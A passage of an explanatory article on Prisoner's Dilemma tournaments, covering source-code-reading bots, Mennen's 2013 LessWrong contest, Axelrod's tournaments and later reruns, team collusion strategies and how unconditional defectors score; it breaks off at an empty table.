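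It is hard to know how much evidence this example provides. Christianity had many other features that could explain its growth, and groups that cooperated with everyone and were destroyed are less likely to be remembered and admired. Many Quakers, who were deeply committed to non-violence, left colonial Pennsylvania's government in the 1750s rather than fight a frontier war.

The argument also works only if observers can still change what they do. The other programs are fixed once the tournament starts, so cooperating with DefectBot can affect how one of them plays only if its designer has already built in a rule for rewarding this, which would make that program a kind of TrollBot. Designers can change their minds between tournaments, and one who saw a program cooperate with everybody might decide to cooperate with it next time. The program would gain 2 points for each designer won over and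 lose 1 point to each DefectBot. But the designer might just as easily conclude that the program is easy to exploit. Cooperating with everyone except DefectBot would show the same generosity towards possible partners without suggesting that.

### What happens when everyone cooperates with DefectBot

Suppose DefectBot enters a tournament with 19 bots that cooperate with everyone. DefectBot scores 3 in each of its 19 matches, for a total of 57. Each of the others scores 2 against each of its 18 fellow cooperators and 0 against DefectBot, for a total of 36. If the 19 defected only against DefectBot, it would score 19 and they would score 37 each.

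| | DefectBot's score | Each other entry's score |
|---|---|---|
| The 19 cooperate with everyone | 57 | 36 |
| The 19 defect against DefectBot only | 19 | 37 |

Each cooperator gives up only one point, but DefectBot gains 38, which moves it from last place by a wide margin to first place by an even wider one.

The effect on the next tournament is worse. If the others cooperate with everyone, a designer who replaces a cooperator with a second DefectBot raises that entry's score from 36 to 55, while the remaining cooperators fall to 34. Each further switch gains the designer 19 points, however many DefectBots there already are, because defecting gains 1 point in every match. If the others defect against DefectBots, the same replacement lowers the entry's score from 37 to 19. Defecting against a DefectBot gains the others only 1 point per match, but it turns submitting one from an advantage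 into a serious mistake.

The total score is slightly higher when everyone cooperates with DefectBot, at 741 points instead of 722. An organiser who wanted to maximise total points and could fix the entries in advance might prefer that. But entrants choose their own programs, and a field of 20 cooperators would score 760 in total.

TrollBots make this problem worse, because they reward other players for keeping DefectBot's score high. LenientBot may be right to cooperate with DefectBot for that reward, but doing so also makes DefectBot a more attractive entry for somebody else. The harm falls mostly on other players and isn't included in 2t − d − p. A designer who will take part in several tournaments therefore has a reason to want a larger gain than the formula requires.

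### Would anyone write a TrollBot?

Barasz and colleagues doubted that anyone would meet a TrollBot that hadn't been built on purpose, because they expected programs either to ignore what the opponent will do, as CooperateBot and DefectBot do, or to respond to it sensibly, as FairBot and PrudentBot do. They described PrudentBot as good enough for such a world, but said they had no formal version of the argument.

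We can reasonably expect more PrudentBots than TrollBots, because PrudentBot's test raises its score by letting it exploit CooperateBots without losing FairBot's cooperation. TrollBot gains no points from its test and can lose them. When LenientBot passes the test and defects, TrollBot scores 0 instead of the 1 it would have scored by defecting. TrollBots also don't cooperate with each other. DefectBot defects against itself, so TrollBot defects against DefectBot and therefore fails its own test.

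This reasoning is weaker for tournaments, where people build programs deliberately and may have goals other than maximizing each program's score. In the six-program field, TrollBot's offer moved DefectBot from a tie for first place to an outright win. A designer who could enter both programs might accept losing a point with TrollBot to get that result. One TrollBot is enough, because DefectBot then gains 2 points and LenientBot only 1. With two TrollBots, LenientBot would gain 3 points and overtake DefectBot.

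A program playing DefectBot can read only DefectBot's code. It can't count the TrollBots and PrudentBots elsewhere in the field, so its designer has to estimate their numbers before the deadline. If the designer expects one DefectBot and four PrudentBots, cooperating with DefectBot is worth it only if they also expect at least three TrollBots. PrudentBot is a published program that scores well, whereas a TrollBot needs a designer willing to lose points for DefectBot's benefit. Without specific evidence of such designers, defecting is the better choice.

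## The 2013 tournament of programs that could read source code

A tournament that Alex Mennen ran on LessWrong in the summer of 2013 provides some evidence about what designers actually submit. This was the contest in which an entrant bluffed about rewarding programs that spared CooperateBot. As far as Mennen knew, it was the first of its kind.

Each entrant wrote a function in Scheme, a version of the programming language Lisp. The function received the opponent's source code as its only input and had to return C or D. Every program played every other program once, and none played a copy of itself. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the program with the highest total won half a bitcoin, worth about $50 at the time.

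Programs could use random numbers, timers and an instruction called "eval", which runs text as code. They could not open files, so a program that needed its own text had to use quining. Mennen allowed one entry per person. Entrants could tell each other how their programs behaved but could not copy each other's code, which ruled out a group of identical CliqueBots.

Mennen's sample entry showed how short a program could be:

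```
sample entry(opponent's code):
    run the opponent's code with CooperateBot's code as its input
    if the result is "cooperate":
        return cooperate
    else:
        return defect
```

### Ten seconds to answer

Mennen stopped any program that took more than ten seconds to return a move. A program that ran out of time, crashed or returned anything except C or D scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if the program had defected. The table shows the score of the player on the left.

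| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects | Opponent gives no valid move |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Player gives no valid move** | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Under these rules, two plain copying programs would simulate each other until time ran out and score 0 each, less than two DefectBots would score.

Mennen chose the penalty so that nobody would gain by failing to answer or by making an opponent fail. A program always scores one point more by defecting than by giving no answer, and it scores no more against an opponent that gives no answer than against one that defects.

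A participant noticed a gap in this. If two programs are going to defect against each other, one can make the other run out of time, which lowers the other's score from 1 to 0 without lowering its own and so helps a designer who wants first place. Mennen didn't expect this to matter much. He argued that a program that analyzes its opponent's code closely enough to get stuck is probably designed to reach mutual cooperation, so cooperating with it would earn more points than stalling it.

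### Three random players come first

In *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013), Mennen published the scores of the 21 entries. Margaret Sy won with 39 points, followed by rpglover64 with 38 and an anonymous entrant called The Black Knight with 36. All three programs ignored the opponent's code and moved at random. Sy's defected 80% of the time, and the other two half the time.

If all 21 programs had cooperated in every match, each would have scored 40, one point more than the winner. If they had all defected, each would have scored 20, the same as the last-placed entry. The actual scores totaled 617, compared with 840 for full cooperation and 420 for full defection. Each act of cooperation adds 1 point to the total and each failure to answer removes 1, so the programs must have cooperated in at least 197 of their 420 moves, or 47%.

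The random players did well partly because many of the other programs worked by simulation. If a program simulates a coin-flipping opponent once and copies the result, it copies a different flip from the one the opponent uses in the real match. Both programs cooperate half the time, independently, and average 1.5 points each. If the simulating program had recognised the coin-flipper and defected, it would have averaged 2 points and the coin-flipper 0.5.

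The field also included three CooperateBots. Sy's program defected against all of them and scored 3 points each time.

### How much was luck

The three CooperateBots behaved identically but scored 24, 28 and 26. They earned 2 points for each opponent that cooperated, so 12, 14 and 13 opponents cooperated with them, respectively. The four-point spread came from opponents that made random choices.

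Sy was also lucky. A program that defects 80% of the time cooperates in four of 20 matches on average, but Sy's cooperated in only one. The chance of cooperating so rarely is about 7%. If the program had cooperated four times and its opponents had made the same moves, it would have scored 36.

One participant ran the whole tournament another 100 times and posted the average scores.

| Entry | How it played | Score in the contest | Average of 100 reruns |
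|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | At random, defecting 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | At random, defecting half the time | 38 | 32.03 |
| The Black Knight | At random, defecting half the time | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Copied opponents that passed a check | 34 | 36.15 |
| BloodyShrimp | Copied opponents unless their code changed size | 34 | 34.37 |
| Quinn | Cooperated with CooperateBots, stalled and defected against the rest | 33 | 37.08 |
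| So8res (NateBot) | Simulated opponents, with many special cases | 33 | 32.93 |
| Three CooperateBots | Always cooperated | 24, 28, 26 | 26.12, 26.06, 26.10 |
| SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot | Looked for certain words in the code | 20 | 24.24 |

Quinn's entry, which had tied for seventh in the contest, now came first, selbram's came second, and Sy's came third. The two coin-flipping programs dropped to sixth and seventh.

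The averages are still somewhat noisy after 100 reruns. The two coin-flippers follow the same strategy but their averages differ by 0.45 points, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Quinn's lead of 0.93 over selbram is more likely to be real. Some programs also used timers, so a faster or slower computer could have changed the results of a few matches.

Random play is a reasonable choice for a contest with one run and one prize. Even if a coin-flipper's opponents always made the same moves, its own coin flips would give its score a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. That spread makes both very high and very low scores more likely, and a designer who cares only about winning is no worse off finishing last than second. BloodyShrimp thought this was probably a large part of why people entered random players.

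### A MimicBot that never cooperated

In the discussion before the deadline, a participant called solipsist posted a program named MimicBot. It works the same way as the ε-grounded FairBot, which Oesterheld published several years later.

selbram entered a MimicBot with an extra check that the opponent could reproduce its own source code properly. CooperateBots and random players don't need their own text, but a program that simulates its opponent against itself does. The check was therefore supposed to pick out other MimicBots to cooperate with and make selbram's program defect against everyone else.

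It defected in all 20 matches. selbram had expected many more MimicBots and much more mutual cooperation.

HonoreDB, another entrant, suggested that the check might require a perfect copy. Many self-reproducing programs first print a version that works the same way but has slightly different text, and only that version prints exact copies of itself. If HonoreDB was right, a program willing to cooperate could fail the check because of how it was written, much as an extra space in an opponent's code makes a CliqueBot defect.

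selbram's score of 34 means that seven opponents cooperated with the program and got nothing back. A design meant for mutual cooperation ended up playing exactly like DefectBot, and it did better on average than every entry except Quinn's.

### Quinn's nine-second wait

Quinn's program cooperated with the three CooperateBots. Against everyone else, it waited nine seconds and then defected.

The wait targeted programs that would run Quinn's code more than once. Quinn expected such programs to find that the code was unfriendly and defect, leaving both with 1 point. If they ran out of time instead, Quinn would still get 1 point and they would get 0.

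HonoreDB's entry was meant to simulate each opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot. If the opponent cooperated both times, the entry would defect, and otherwise it would act like a MimicBot. Two simulations of Quinn's program take 18 seconds, so HonoreDB's entry ran out of time.

Stalling can backfire, because an opponent that runs out of time can't cooperate by mistake. HonoreDB's entry cooperated with selbram's, which defected against everyone, and Quinn later wondered whether waiting had been a good idea. If HonoreDB's entry would also have cooperated with Quinn's, Quinn lost 2 points in that match by waiting. The wait would have taken 1 point from a defecting opponent, but it took none from a cooperating one, since a cooperator facing a defector scores 0 anyway.

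As a defence, the four longest programs, by selbram, BloodyShrimp, nshepperd and So8res, ran simulations in separate processes that they could stop. Another possible defence was to delete the waiting instruction from the opponent's code before running it. Quinn had heard of this idea and added a trap that detected it by comparing times, but no entry set the trap off.

### MimicBots with ranks

Shortly before the deadline, So8res posted a tutorial for a different kind of MimicBot, which uses a counter instead of a random chance of stopping.

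```
MimicBot of rank N (opponent's code):
    if N = 0:
        return cooperate
    else:
        return the opponent's move against a MimicBot of rank N − 1
```

Rank 0 is CooperateBot, and rank 1 behaves like Mennen's sample entry. When two MimicBots of any ranks meet, the counters decrease until one program in the chain reaches rank 0 and cooperates. Every program above it then cooperates too.

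An opponent can exploit a particular rank, but it then loses points against the next rank up. Suppose a program defects against rank 10 and cooperates with every other rank. Rank 10 runs it against rank 9, where it cooperates, so rank 10 cooperates and the program scores 3 instead of 2. But rank 11 runs it against rank 10, where it defects, so rank 11 defects and the program scores 0 instead of 2. So8res suggested that entrants choose different ranks, perhaps at random, so that nobody could gain by guessing one.

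After the contest, nshepperd explained a weakness in this design, using PrudentBot as the example. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so rank 1 defects against PrudentBot. PrudentBot can prove this and defects against rank 1. Rank 2 bases its move on that match, so it defects too, and so does every higher rank. An opponent that defects against CooperateBot and can't be exploited never reaches mutual cooperation with any of these MimicBots.

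So8res's entry, NateBot, averaged 32.93 points, about the same as the coin-flippers. A participant who read its code thought it dealt mostly with special cases that never came up. So8res had doubted in the tutorial that anyone would be foolish enough to submit a CooperateBot, but three people did.

BloodyShrimp wrote a program to exploit MimicBots that followed the tutorial. It recorded the size of its opponent's code and defected if the size changed between simulations. BloodyShrimp expected some MimicBots to choose a rank at random and then leave the code for choosing it out of their later copies. But the program mostly caught simple entries like Mennen's sample, which test an opponent against a short CooperateBot instead of a copy of themselves.

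A commenter on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* concluded that the entrants who tried hardest had prepared for each other and neglected the simple programs. BloodyShrimp partly disagreed, arguing that some entrants with elaborate programs had knowingly left simple opponents unexploited as a side effect of trying to trick complicated ones, and that their mistake was to expect too many complicated programs.

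### What cooperation earned

The average scores also show roughly how much cooperation several entries received. Each program's score is 20, plus 2 for each opponent that cooperated with it, minus 1 for each opponent it cooperated with. The middle column below follows from how each program played, assuming that selbram's program also defected throughout the reruns.

| Entry | Opponents it cooperated with | Opponents that cooperated with it | Average score |
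|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBots | 20 | 13.0 | 26.1 |
| Coin-flippers | 10 | 11.1 | 32.3 |
| Sy | 4 | 9.5 | 35.0 |
| Quinn | 3 | 10.0 | 37.1 |
| selbram | 0 | 8.1 | 36.2 |

One person who submitted a CooperateBot had read the discussion and expected other programs to cooperate with it while failing to cooperate with each other. This was partly right, since the CooperateBots received more cooperation than any other program in the table. But selbram's program gained 20 points by cooperating with 20 fewer opponents than the CooperateBots did, and lost 10 points because only five fewer opponents cooperated with it.

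Quinn's program gave up 3 points by cooperating with the CooperateBots. Quinn hoped this would trick entries that tested how an opponent treats CooperateBot. The program received about two more cooperations than selbram's, worth 4 points. This fits the plan, but the two programs' code also differed in other ways, and some entries reacted to the code itself.

### Who cooperated with a constant defector

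Quinn had expected people to enter DefectBots, but nobody did. The closest substitute is selbram's program, which seven programs cooperated with. After the contest, a participant called hylleddin checked those seven and found that five would always have cooperated with a plain DefectBot.

Three of them were the CooperateBots. Their designers chose to cooperate with everyone, but not because they wanted to help a defector. One designer wanted a baseline for judging the other entries and didn't know Scheme well enough to write the more complex bots they had tried in Python. A CooperateBot had also done fairly well in that designer's own trial tournament, although it lost points to random players and DefectBots.

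SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot would also have cooperated with DefectBot, because DefectBot's code contains none of the words "quine", "eval" or "thread". The bot searched its opponent's code for these words but did not analyse what the code did. It cooperated with selbram's program because that program's code contained "quine".

The fifth may have been a simple bot whose author noticed that it cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself. The author took this as a bad sign but didn't bother to fix it.

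The two exceptions were Sy's random player, which happened to cooperate in that match, and HonoreDB's entry. HonoreDB had meant the entry to punish programs for cooperating with DefectBot, but it had problems running on other systems, and HonoreDB cut it down in a hurry. Neither HonoreDB nor hylleddin was sure why the entry cooperated with selbram's program.

These cases involve a policy of cooperating with everyone, a crude rule, a flaw that its author knew about, a random choice and perhaps a bug. No designer explained the cooperation as a way to get a third program to reward them for cooperating with DefectBot, and participants described no entry that worked like TrollBot. Since no entry rewarded cooperation with a constant defector and HonoreDB's entry tried to punish it, such cooperation could only have lost points in this field.

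A DefectBot, a program with a single instruction, would probably have finished near the top of the table, largely because so many entries cooperated without any way of making sure that their opponents would too. If HonoreDB's entry had defected against it and every other entry had treated it like selbram's program, it would have averaged between 34 and 36 points.

### No proof searches and no second run

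No participant described an entry that searched for proofs, so the tournament didn't test Barasz and colleagues' FairBot and PrudentBot. Before the deadline, a participant had warned that such an entry would need to contain a theorem prover and prove things about both its own prover and its opponent's. The ten-second limit made proof search even less practical.

The closest entry was nshepperd's, which used simulation to check whether the opponent would cooperate if nshepperd's program did. An earlier version also required the opponent to defect against DefectBot, as PrudentBot does. nshepperd removed that condition because it would have made the program exploit CooperateBots, and entries that tested how their opponents treated a CooperateBot would then have defected against it. nshepperd later thought removing the condition had probably been a mistake, because the field included three CooperateBots.

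A coding error in nshepperd's program mattered more. The program replaced Scheme's "eval" with its own version, which didn't accept every form of the instruction that other programs used. It crashed whenever it simulated a program that used an unsupported form, so its low score of 25 points is very little evidence about the strategy.

The low scores of the more ambitious programs are therefore weak evidence against conditional cooperation. Many of their designers hardly knew the language they had to use, and none could test their programs against the other entries. Programs that rely on finding partners also need enough of them, and a third of the field (four random players and three CooperateBots) made moves that didn't depend on the opponent.

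Participants suggested running each match many times, using a more familiar language, and letting programs run their opponents but not read their code. One proposed a tournament with several generations, in which programs would have to do well against other successful programs instead of whatever people submitted. Mennen was somewhat disappointed with the results and said he would hold another contest only if he found rules that made it easier to write an effective program.

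## Defectors in repeated-game tournaments, from Axelrod to the 2025 rerun

Most Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments have used the repeated game, in which programs choose moves based on their opponent's past moves instead of its code. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash described one strategy for this game, now called Grim, in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. Grim cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects for the rest of the match. Nash noted that two players using Grim are in equilibrium if the number of rounds is indefinite.

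### How Tit for Tat can lose its matches and win the tournament

Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, is more forgiving than Grim. In a 100-round match with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, it loses to DefectBot 99 to 102. DefectBot gains its 3-point lead in the first round, and both score 1 in each of the other 99 rounds.

Tit for Tat can never outscore its opponent. It defects only in reply to a defection, so it never defects more often than the opponent does. The opponent can defect at most one more time than Tit for Tat, which is worth 3 points.

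But two Tit for Tats score 200 each. The table shows a tournament with two Tit for Tats and eight DefectBots, where a program plays a copy of itself only if somebody else entered one.

| | Matches won | Matches drawn | Matches lost | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each Tit for Tat | 0 | 1 | 8 | 992 |
| Each DefectBot | 2 | 7 | 0 | 904 |

An entrant who submits Tit for Tat instead of DefectBot gains 98 points for every Tit for Tat already in the field and loses 1 point for every DefectBot. Cooperating with a DefectBot in a single-round match loses the same 1 point, but in a long match, cooperating in the first round can lead to 99 more rounds of cooperation if the opponent is willing.

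In real tournaments too, a strategy can win most of its matches without being among the top scorers. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Harper, Knight and colleagues ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times. DefectBot won about 162 of its 175 matches each time but did not reach the top 15 by score. The strategy with the highest average score won about 48 matches, and Tit for Tat never won one.

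### Axelrod's two tournaments

In 1979 Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, invited game theorists to submit programs for a round-robin tournament of the repeated game. Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes the design. Axelrod received 14 entries and added one that moved at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, and he ran the whole tournament five times to even out chance. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in most later tournaments of the repeated game. (With these payoffs, DefectBot would beat Tit for Tat by 104 to 99 over 100 rounds.)

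Tit for Tat won. Anatol Rapoport had submitted it, and it was the shortest program in the field.

JOSS, an entry that shows how cleverer programs went wrong, played like Tit for Tat, except that 10% of the time it defected after the opponent had cooperated. After it first did this to Tit for Tat, the two programs took turns defecting because each copied the other's last move. JOSS's next unprovoked defection came in a round when Tit for Tat was also defecting, and both defected in every round after that. This hurt JOSS more than it hurt Tit for Tat, because JOSS did the same to one partner after another.

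Axelrod also replayed the tournament with extra strategies. He found that Tit for Two Tats, which retaliates only after two defections, would have won instead of Tit for Tat if anyone had entered it.

Axelrod advertised the second tournament in computer hobbyist magazines and sent every entrant his analysis of the first. He kept the number of rounds secret so that nobody could plan to defect in the last one. The tournament drew 63 entries, and Tit for Tat won again. Axelrod concluded that it succeeded because it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, it doesn't try to outscore its opponent, and it is simple enough for others to understand.

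Entrants to Axelrod's second tournament knew how well Tit for Tat had done in the first. Many of them designed programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it, as Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. In their reconstruction, the programs cooperate in 75% of all moves, and those that cooperate less than half the time all rank in the bottom 14%.

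### Unconditional strategies, with and without mistakes

How CooperateBot and DefectBot fare in a repeated game depends partly on whether programs make mistakes. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, tested 18 strategies in 200-round matches. They ran the tournament once without errors and once with "noise", where each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. The table gives average points per round.

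| | Without noise | With 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 2.647 (4th) | 2.245 (6th) |
| CooperateBot | 2.332 (10th) | 2.043 (18th) |
| DefectBot | 2.175 (15th) | 2.278 (5th) |

Without noise, DefectBot earns little more than 1 point per round from any opponent that retaliates. With noise, it gains from opponents that cooperate by accident, while CooperateBot falls to last place. The programs that retaliate lose much of their advantage because accidental defections set off cycles of retaliation between them.

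A strong result for DefectBot in a noisy tournament mostly shows that the other strategies had trouble keeping up cooperation after a mistake. It is therefore poor evidence that defecting is a good way to treat partners willing to cooperate.

### Southampton's team and its leader

In 2004 and 2005, researchers marked the anniversary of Axelrod's tournaments by holding new versions that added noise and let people enter several programs each. A team from the University of Southampton won the 2004 contest with programs that recognised each other by their opening moves and then helped one of them win.

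Delahaye and Mathieu had used a similar method in the 1990s. They entered helpers in a contest where a player could leave a match early and collect 2 points for each remaining round. The helpers defected for fifty rounds and then cooperated. Most opponents had left by then, but the program the helpers were meant to support stayed and defected against them once they started cooperating.

The Southampton helpers were more selective about whom they helped. Every program began with a fixed sequence of moves that identified it to teammates as the team's leader or an ordinary member, and its later moves depended on the opponent.

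| | Against the leader | Against an ordinary member | Against a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates twice, then plays Tit for Tat |
| **Ordinary member** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |

Ordinary members were designed to cooperate with the leader even though it would defect. A member scored 0 per round instead of the 1 it would have scored by defecting, and the leader scored 5 instead of 1. As with the helpers that Filan wished he had entered, the team accepted a lower combined score (5 points per round instead of the 6 from mutual cooperation) to get one program into first place.

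The team's ordinary members defected against every stranger, including any DefectBot, and stopped cooperating with a supposed fellow member if it began to defect. A rival could have exploited them by giving the leader's signal, but it had little chance to learn the signal because each program met each opponent only once.

Noise could garble the signal. With a three-move signal and 10% noise, two teammates recognised each other only 53% of the time. Rogers and colleagues used a method from communication theory, adding redundant moves to the signal so that the receiver could correct errors. Their 2004 programs used seven opening moves and could correct one mistake, which raised the recognition rate to 72%. Their 2005 programs used fifteen moves and could correct three mistakes, which raised it to 89%. A longer signal left fewer rounds in which to help the leader, but in a 200-round match the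 better recognition outweighed that loss.

The winning leader in 2004 scored 13% more than the best program from outside the team. University of Southampton (2004) announced that the team's solution beat standard Tit for Tat. But the leader played Tit for Tat against programs outside its team, so its margin came largely from its helpers. Rogers and colleagues report entering four teams of 28 programs, 112 in all. The press report *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a lower figure of 60 programs out of 223 entries. The team's own count is probably more reliable, and would mean that about half the field came from Southampton.

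In 2005 the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs, and many more researchers entered teams. In the contest without noise, three different teams had a program in the top four. Southampton won the noisy contest again, this time by 5%.

The helpers usually finish near the bottom in contests without noise, but with noise they did well. Rogers and colleagues added one leader and four ordinary members to their test field of 18 strategies. The leader averaged 2.57 points per round, the members about 2.29 and the best outsider 2.22. Members that recognised each other ignored accidental defections and kept cooperating, which earned them more than they lost to the leader. Eliminating the lowest-scoring programs after each round therefore didn't solve the problem. The team won every contest when the researchers based eliminations on cumulative scores.

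### The 2011 contest on LessWrong

The forum LessWrong held a tournament of the repeated game in 2011, two years before its contest for programs that could read source code. The 2011 tournament attracted 25 entries. The organiser counted identical programs once, which left 21 strategies, and added a random player. Every match lasted 100 rounds, and the entrants knew this in advance. In each round, a player scored 7 for defecting against a cooperator, 4 if both cooperated, 1 if both defected, and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

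Four people submitted DefectBot, more than submitted any other strategy. The one copy that played won every match except one draw, but it scored only 3,174 points, fewer than the random player. The five strategies closest to Tit for Tat averaged 7,197. One of the five was Tit for Tat with a tiny change, which its author made to get around the rule about identical programs and fill the field with programs that would punish defectors.

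The winning strategy played Tit for Tat with two changes. It always defected in the last two rounds, and if the opponent defected before round 7, it defected for the rest of the match. No program that always waited for the opponent to defect first finished in the top five. Such programs had no protection against an opponent that waited until the end to defect.

The contest also had an evolutionary stage. It began with 90 copies of each strategy, matched them at random, and gave higher-scoring strategies more copies in the next generation. DefectBot died out by generation 6. The strategy that had won the round robin also had the most copies after 100 generations.

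The organiser later ran a longer version that included strategies from readers of his blog. After about 600 generations, only three strategies were left. Two defected in the last two rounds, and the third defected in the last three. The third beat the others by 397 points to 390 in every match, and by generation 1,000 it made up over two thirds of the population. This step-by-step shift towards earlier defection follows the theoretical argument about a known last round, but it stopped at three rounds because nobody had entered a similar program that defected in the last four.

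Two entries tried to recognise copies of themselves, as the Southampton programs had. One, EvilAlliance, opened with five defections as its signal. It had no copies to meet in the round robin, so it behaved like DefectBot and finished near the bottom. In the evolutionary stage it started with 90 copies out of 1,980, too few to make up for its losses against other programs, and it too was gone by generation 6. A recognition signal helps only if the program meets enough teammates or, like Southampton's leader, also plays well against other programs.

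### The 2014 contest, with simulation

In 2014 another LessWrong member ran a tournament that combined repeated play with simulation. Each match lasted 100 rounds, and before each move a bot could simulate its opponent to see what the opponent would do later. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round robin, the lower-scoring bots dropped out and the rest played again. The organiser ran the whole contest, which had eleven entries, 1,000 times.

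DefectBot never got past the first round robin. CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot tied for first place. DavidMonRoBot ran simulations to check whether the opponent would punish a defection. If so, it played Tit for Tat, and otherwise it looked for the most profitable moves. A bot that works this way can defect against DefectBot from the first round and save the point that Tit for Tat loses in that round. But DavidMonRoBot's author thought plain Tit for Tat would have done about as well, because all but three entries simulated their opponents.

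The elimination format rewarded a bot for lowering its rivals' scores. TatForTit, which finished fourth, won 32 of the 1,000 contests. In those contests it reached a stage with CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot, where cooperating throughout would have given every bot 300 points per match. TatForTit defected against CheeseBot in round 98, and both defected in the last two rounds, for a score of 298 to 293. Compared with full cooperation, TatForTit lost 2 points and CheeseBot lost 7, so CheeseBot was eliminated. TatForTit then beat DavidMonRoBot 300 to 295 in the final.

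### Rerunning Axelrod's second tournament

In 2025, Knight and colleagues checked the popular claims that Tit for Tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments and that it is therefore the best strategy for the repeated game. The code of the first tournament is lost, but a file with all 63 entries to the second still exists. The researchers got the old Fortran programs to run on modern computers and had them play each other again.

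Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance and used them for every pair of programs, but his article lists only four: 63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds. He gave the average as 151, so the missing length must be about 156.

Tit for Tat won again in the 2025 rerun, coming first in 63% of 25,000 runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had finished third in the original tournament, won 31%. With different random numbers, Borufsen's program might well have won Axelrod's tournament and become the famous one.

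Most of the other rankings changed little. Among the top programs, one by Danny Champion moved the most, falling from second place to twelfth. Its code contained a mistake that let a count from one match carry over into the next. The researchers corrected the mistake but don't know whether it affected the original result.

They then added strategies from Axelrod-Python, a public collection of programs for the repeated game. The collection had 209 strategies that were not in the original field. They ran a tournament for every possible group of one, two, three or four of these newcomers, almost 79 million in all. Tit for Tat won 85% of the tournaments with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four.

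In *A new preprint*, Knight argues that this result reflects how unusually well the original field suited Tit for Tat, rather than Tit for Tat's general strength, and that it was a mistake to generalise from that field. A few newcomers can't change much when 63 of the opponents stay the same.

In the largest tournament, all 272 strategies played each other, and Tit for Tat did not win. The best entry from Axelrod's tournament was Borufsen's, which ranked 16th with 2.735 points per round, compared with the winner's 2.802.

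### What does best now

Machine learning produced eleven of the top fifteen strategies in the large tournament. Harper and colleagues had developed them by having a computer try many versions of a strategy against a large collection of opponents and keep improving the ones that scored best. The winner uses a 64-entry table to choose whether to cooperate or defect, based on the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two moves and its own last two moves. Because the opponent's first two moves remain part of every lookup, the strategy can respond differently to opponents that open differently for the whole match.

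The best trained strategies never defect first, and they cooperate with one another. They retaliate quickly against weaker programs and exploit some of them. So Axelrod's advice not to defect first still holds when there is no noise, but his advice to keep a strategy simple and not to envy the opponent has held up less well. Knight and colleagues recommend being "a little envious" and consider cleverness acceptable.

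These strategies had an advantage because they had trained against many of the programs they later faced. The 2025 tournament is a partial check on this, since it added the original Fortran entries and the trained strategies still ranked highest. A field of new programs designed to beat them would be a harder test.

People can still design competitive strategies by hand. OmegaTitForTat, which Slany and Kienreich had entered in the anniversary contests (*Mr. Nice Guy and the Cosa Nostra*), came third in the large tournament. It plays much like Tit for Tat but can detect when both players are stuck defecting and try to get out.

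Noise changes the ranking again. In Harper and colleagues' tournament with 5% noise, a strategy designed to cope with errors won, followed by two that had trained with noise. Some of Axelrod's old entries also did better with noise. In the tournament of 272 strategies, the best of these entries ranked fifth with 1% noise and third with 5%. Their extra rules for dealing with trouble had helped little in the cooperative field they were written for.

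### The cost of forgiving a DefectBot

One of the players has to cooperate after a defection to end a feud that began by accident. Generous Tit for Tat does this at random, a third of the time when Tit for Tat would defect. But it does the same against DefectBot. In a 100-round match with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, it cooperates about 34 times and loses by 168 points to 66 on average, whereas Tit for Tat loses by 102 to 99.

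The ε-grounded FairBot takes a similar loss from the random step that ends its simulations, but here the random step ends feuds. Whether that benefit outweighs the loss depends on how many opponents will return to cooperating. When Knight and colleagues added the strategies from a smaller 2012 tournament to Axelrod's cooperative field, two generous versions of Tit for Tat finished first and third, and the original finished fourth. In Rogers and colleagues' noisy field, which had more programs that defected regardless of what their opponents did, Generous Tit for Tat finished three places behind Tit for Tat.

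A program can lose fewer points to defectors by keeping a record of the opponent's moves. Borufsen's program tries to break out of feuds, but every 25 rounds it checks how often the opponent has cooperated. If the opponent seems to be moving at random or defects nearly all the time, the program gives up and defects. Borufsen's program finished tenth, ahead of Tit for Tat, when Knight and colleagues added 1% noise to the original field.

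## Evolving populations of programs, and language models as players

In the evolutionary stage of the 2011 LessWrong contest, high-scoring strategies became more common and DefectBot soon died out. Duclaux and colleagues ran a similar experiment with programs that read each other's code and move only once.

Their payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1, so cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the opponent's by 3. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating also lowers the player's score by 1 point but raises the opponent's by only 2.

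### Eight programs and their scores

The main experiment uses CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four programs that work by simulation:

- TitForTatBot runs the opponent against CooperateBot and makes the same move as the opponent, like Mennen's sample entry in 2013.
- DBot runs the opponent against DefectBot and makes the opposite move.
- OBot cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
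- EBot defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with either CooperateBot or a plain copying program.

The table shows the score of the program on the left, for large proof-length limits. The last column is that program's average score when all eight programs are equally common.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | TitForTatBot | DBot | OBot | EBot | DupocBot | CupodBot | Average |
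|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
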